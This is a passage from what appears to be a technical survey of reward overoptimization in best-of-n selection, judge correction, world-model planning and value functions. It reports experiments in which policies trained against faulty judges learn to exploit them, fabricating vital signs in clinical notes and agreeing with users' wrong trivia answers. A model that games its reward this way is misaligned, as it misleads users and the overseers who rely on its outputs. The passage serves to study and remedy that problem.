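Aouad and colleagues designed a larger experiment to find that law. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed reference model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in total. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each.

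They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For best-of-n, they tried many values of n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward. They also reweighted the same answers by exponential tilting at different temperatures. Their theory gives an upper bound on the gain that grows with the square root of log M, so they compared this form with three others. The table shows R², the share of variation in the peak gain that each form explains.

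| Proxy and labels | Selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | Exponential tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

A random model of human choice produced the noisy labels, reversing 33.6% of them. The pattern held despite this noise, and it was the same for best-of-n and exponential tilting.

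The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They separate √(log M) from log M much less clearly, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the smallest. With a hundred times more data, the predicted further gain would be 59% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under √(log M), and 74% under log M.

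These gains are also a best case, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak. Someone without a gold model might stop too early or too late. The researchers did not train a policy against the proxies, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next tests.

### Choosing how hard to select

Stopping at the peak requires some information about the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues proposed getting it from a single calibration sample, which a more expensive judge scores once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, replaces each proxy score with its rank, scaled to between 0 and 1, and finds the selection strength at which the expected true reward stops rising.

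Under best-of-n, the chosen answer's rank u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. Raising n slightly changes this density by a fraction proportional to 1 + n log u, which is negative for ranks below exp(−1/n) and positive above. This threshold is 0.905 at n = 10. HedgeTune searches for the n at which the true reward gained above the threshold equals the true reward lost below it. For soft best-of-n, as for exponential tilting, the condition is that the proxy rank and the true reward have zero covariance under the current policy.

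They also proposed a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution and adds one. When it reaches the same expected rank as an exact exponential tilt of the ranks, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher. It has one setting to tune, whereas soft best-of-n has two.

In a first test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this mismatch affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n = 50 onwards. Ordinary best-of-n does worse because a batch of 50 answers contains at least one from the faulty top 5% with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92, and it then always picks a faulty one.

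The second test used a gold model trained on human preferences and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning each method let it reach the peak and avoid the decline. The best choice was to do no selection if the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start.

The method can only avoid errors that appear in the calibration sample. In the running example, 100 labelled draws from the starting policy often don't include D. The true reward then seems to keep rising with n, so the tuning picks the largest n allowed, even though best-of-100 does worse than no selection.

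### Labelling the outputs that optimization will favour

Dandapanthula and colleagues addressed this problem in October 2026 with envelope sampling, a method that changes which outputs get labels. It is for a designer who can get only a few expert labels and wants to correct an automated judge before training against it. Designers usually label outputs from the current model, which rarely makes the errors that training will later amplify.

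Training a model against the uncorrected judge exposes those errors. In the running example, ten draws from the starting policy include D with probability 10%. At η = 1, the optimized policy chooses D 35% of the time, so ten draws include D with probability 99%.

The envelope also allows for the corrected judge favouring somewhat different outputs. To build it, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward function within a stated distance of the judge. They give each output the highest probability it could reach after optimization against any of these functions, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The result resembles the model optimized against the judge, but with more weight on its rarer outputs. To sample from it, one draws outputs from the optimized model and accepts rare ones more often than common ones.

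They prove that the loss from training against the corrected judge is at most

(1/2η) × coverage × variance of the remaining error.

Coverage is the largest factor by which a model trained against a plausible reward could produce an output more often than the labelling process samples it. The envelope minimizes the worst case of this factor.

The main experiment trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored how complete the notes were, so it rewarded notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided the reference scores. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

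| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with notes from the starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness improved with both corrected judges. Envelope sampling prevented the damage seen with the usual labels, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model.

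A second experiment isolated the effect of the labels. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on answers from the starting model, but 256 envelope labels lowered it to 2.1%. Collecting a label for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, but more than 14,000 from the starting model.

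Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theory treats training as an exact exponential tilt. It also assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge, which the designer usually cannot check. In the clinical experiment, a language model rather than physicians provided the reference scores. The method also requires an initial optimization against the faulty judge, so the designer has to handle a model that exploits it.

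### Planners that exploit a learned model

A planner can reach a bad plan even when the goal is correct, because its model may predict the wrong outcome. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which are neural networks that predict the features of future camera images from a sequence of actions. The planner searches for the sequence whose predicted final image is closest to a picture of the goal.

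For CEM, they drew 300 action sequences per round, kept the best 30 and repeated this for 30 rounds. They carried out the current plan in the simulator after every round, always from the same starting state. On a task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door into another room, the success rate with DINO-WM changed as follows:

| Round | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
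| 60 | 28% |

Meanwhile, the cost that the model predicted kept falling. This is overoptimization with the error in the model instead of the reward. Tian and colleagues also measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. The average share fell from 85% in round 10 to 44% in round 20, so the later rounds selected plans mostly on the model's errors.

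They then counted the problems that a planner solved in some round but failed to solve with its final plan. The next table shows these losses as a share of the problems solved in any round, for the four cases in which they tested both planners.

| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, moving a cube with a robot arm | 16% | 17% |
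| LeWM, moving between two rooms | 7% | 7% |

MPPI lost more on Wall and about as many on the other two tasks. This fits the earlier calculation of how much weight each planner can give to one faulty plan, but the experiment does not isolate the weights as the cause. The two planners had the same sampling budget on JEPA-WM, which does not ensure that their searches moved equally far. MPPI also solved more problems overall on the two-room task, 86% against 77%.

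The high losses on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, but the model predicted only half the distance an action would move the agent, so the planners chose actions that were too large. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate to 82%.

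### Repairing the plans

Without corrected data, the remedies differed widely. The table shows the success rate of CEM's final plan on Wall with DINO-WM.

| Remedy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Three times as many samples | 45% |
| Keep every action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop at the best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Check the actions against the predicted states | 76% |

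The last row shows the remedy that Tian and colleagues proposed. The world model predicts one state for every five actions. They trained a small second network that takes two consecutive states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. During planning, this network estimates the sums from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty when the estimates differ from the sums in the plan. A plan that reaches the goal only because the model mispredicts the effect of its actions tends to fail this check. The check increased planning time by at most 3.1%.

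With JEPA-WM, it raised MPPI's success rate on Wall from 56% to 94%. It helped on all seven combinations of model, task and planner that had lost at least 14% of their solved problems, and the gain was statistically significant on five of them. It gave no significant gain where the planner had few such losses, and on one pushing task the success rate fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the losses first, on about 50 problems.

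Limiting actions to the training range lowered success on the other tasks, from 64% to 61% on the cube task and from 77% to 70% on the two-room task. Without the limit, only 3% of the actions on the cube task were out of range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The ensemble penalty applies to plans on which several models disagree. It helped less than the check here, perhaps because all the models learned from the same mislabelled positions. Okada and Taniguchi saw much larger gains when they averaged returns over five networks before weighting, but their networks had no shared labelling mistake.

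Other remedies keep the search near familiar data. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trains a network to reconstruct states from the training data and adds its reconstruction error to CEM's cost function, which penalizes unfamiliar predicted states. Tian and colleagues found that novelty scores of this kind, applied to final plans, barely separated failures from successes. The best score based on the model's predictions reached 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planner had already chosen plans whose predicted endings looked realistic, whether or not the plans would work.

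*Back on Track* (2026) limits the actions instead of the predicted states. It centres CEM's samples on the action of an existing policy and varies them in directions that occur in the collected data. This reduced exploitation of the world model but did not eliminate it.

Replanning also recovers much of the loss. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, then replans from the new position. After two plans, CEM solved 88% of the problems, compared with 89% with the check. On the cube task, replanning alone solved 70%, and adding the check raised this to 81%.

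### Value functions that are too optimistic

Planners that look only a few steps ahead usually add a learned estimate of the return beyond the horizon, so an error in this estimate affects every plan. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this error in TD-MPC2, a widely used agent that plans with MPPI and also trains a policy network and a value function. They compared the agent's value estimates with the average return of 100 episodes under the policy network.

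| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

MPO corrects overestimated action values through new experience because its policy chooses the actions. TD-MPC2 collects data with a planner, but its value function learns to predict the policy network's return. If the policy network prefers an overrated action that the planner avoids, the agent doesn't try that action, so new data don't correct the error.

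Planning ahead gives little protection against errors in the value function. Lin and colleagues show that planning H steps ahead multiplies the effect of a value error by at most γᴴ⁻¹, compared with acting on the value function directly. With γ = 0.99 and five steps, that factor is 0.96, which guarantees a reduction of only about 4%.

Their remedy, which takes fewer than ten lines of code, adds a term that keeps the policy network near the planner's actions. It greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks. On 14 humanoid tasks, the average return after two million steps more than doubled. On seven other tasks the average gain was slight, and most of it came from the dog tasks. Training the policy network only to imitate the planner worked almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it, so most of the benefit seems to come from staying near the data. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026)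 builds on this constraint and also changes how the critic learns and how MPPI estimates value at the end of a plan.

Value functions can also underestimate good actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value function on actions from a stronger agent, BMPC. When TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, MPPI, it greatly underestimated these actions and predicted almost the same value for every episode. Training with MPPI made the underestimates much smaller, probably because the planner's random samples had explored more of the good actions. These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, who tested the actions that TD-MPC2's own policy preferred. Training had selected those actions partly for their high estimates, whereas *Dream-MPC* tested good actions that the agent had rarely seen.

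### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares reward-weighted regression, REPS, MPO, MPPI and the cross-entropy method (CEM) on the same faulty reward at equal KL divergence. The closest is Tian and colleagues' comparison of CEM and MPPI, which used the same faulty models but did not match the divergence. None of the experiments trains a controller with MPO in a faulty simulator, or compares reward-weighted regression with policy gradients on a faulty reward for text, robots or image generators. Chaudhry's comparison of rejection sampling with GRPO measured accuracy on a counting task, so it does not show how either method would respond to a checker that makes mistakes.

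The running example illustrates what such a comparison might find. Because it has a single state, REPS, MPO's E-step and MPPI's weights all produce the same exponential tilt when averages are exact. The table compares the three remaining weighting rules at a KL divergence of log 2 = 0.69 nats from the starting policy, whose true reward is 1.67.

| Weights | D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
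| Exponential (REPS, MPO, MPPI), η = 1.2 | 23% | 3.08 | 1.72 |
| Proportional (reward-weighted regression), about 2.5 rounds | 15% | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| Equal for the top half (cross-entropy method) | 2% | 2.46 | 2.34 |

At a fixed KL divergence, the exponential tilt necessarily has the highest proxy reward, but it also has the lowest true reward. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence alone, so a second comparison uses an equal proxy reward of 3.0. The true rewards are then 1.75, 2.11 and 2.74, and the ranking is the same.

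This order depends on the error. At the same divergence, the second proxy, which slightly overrates the common action A, leads all three rules to choose A every time. A useful experiment would therefore need at least two kinds of reward error, one on rare outputs and one on common ones. It would also need three things missing from the example: small batches, neural networks that cannot copy the target exactly, and tasks with many steps, where REPS, MPO and MPPI no longer give the same policy.
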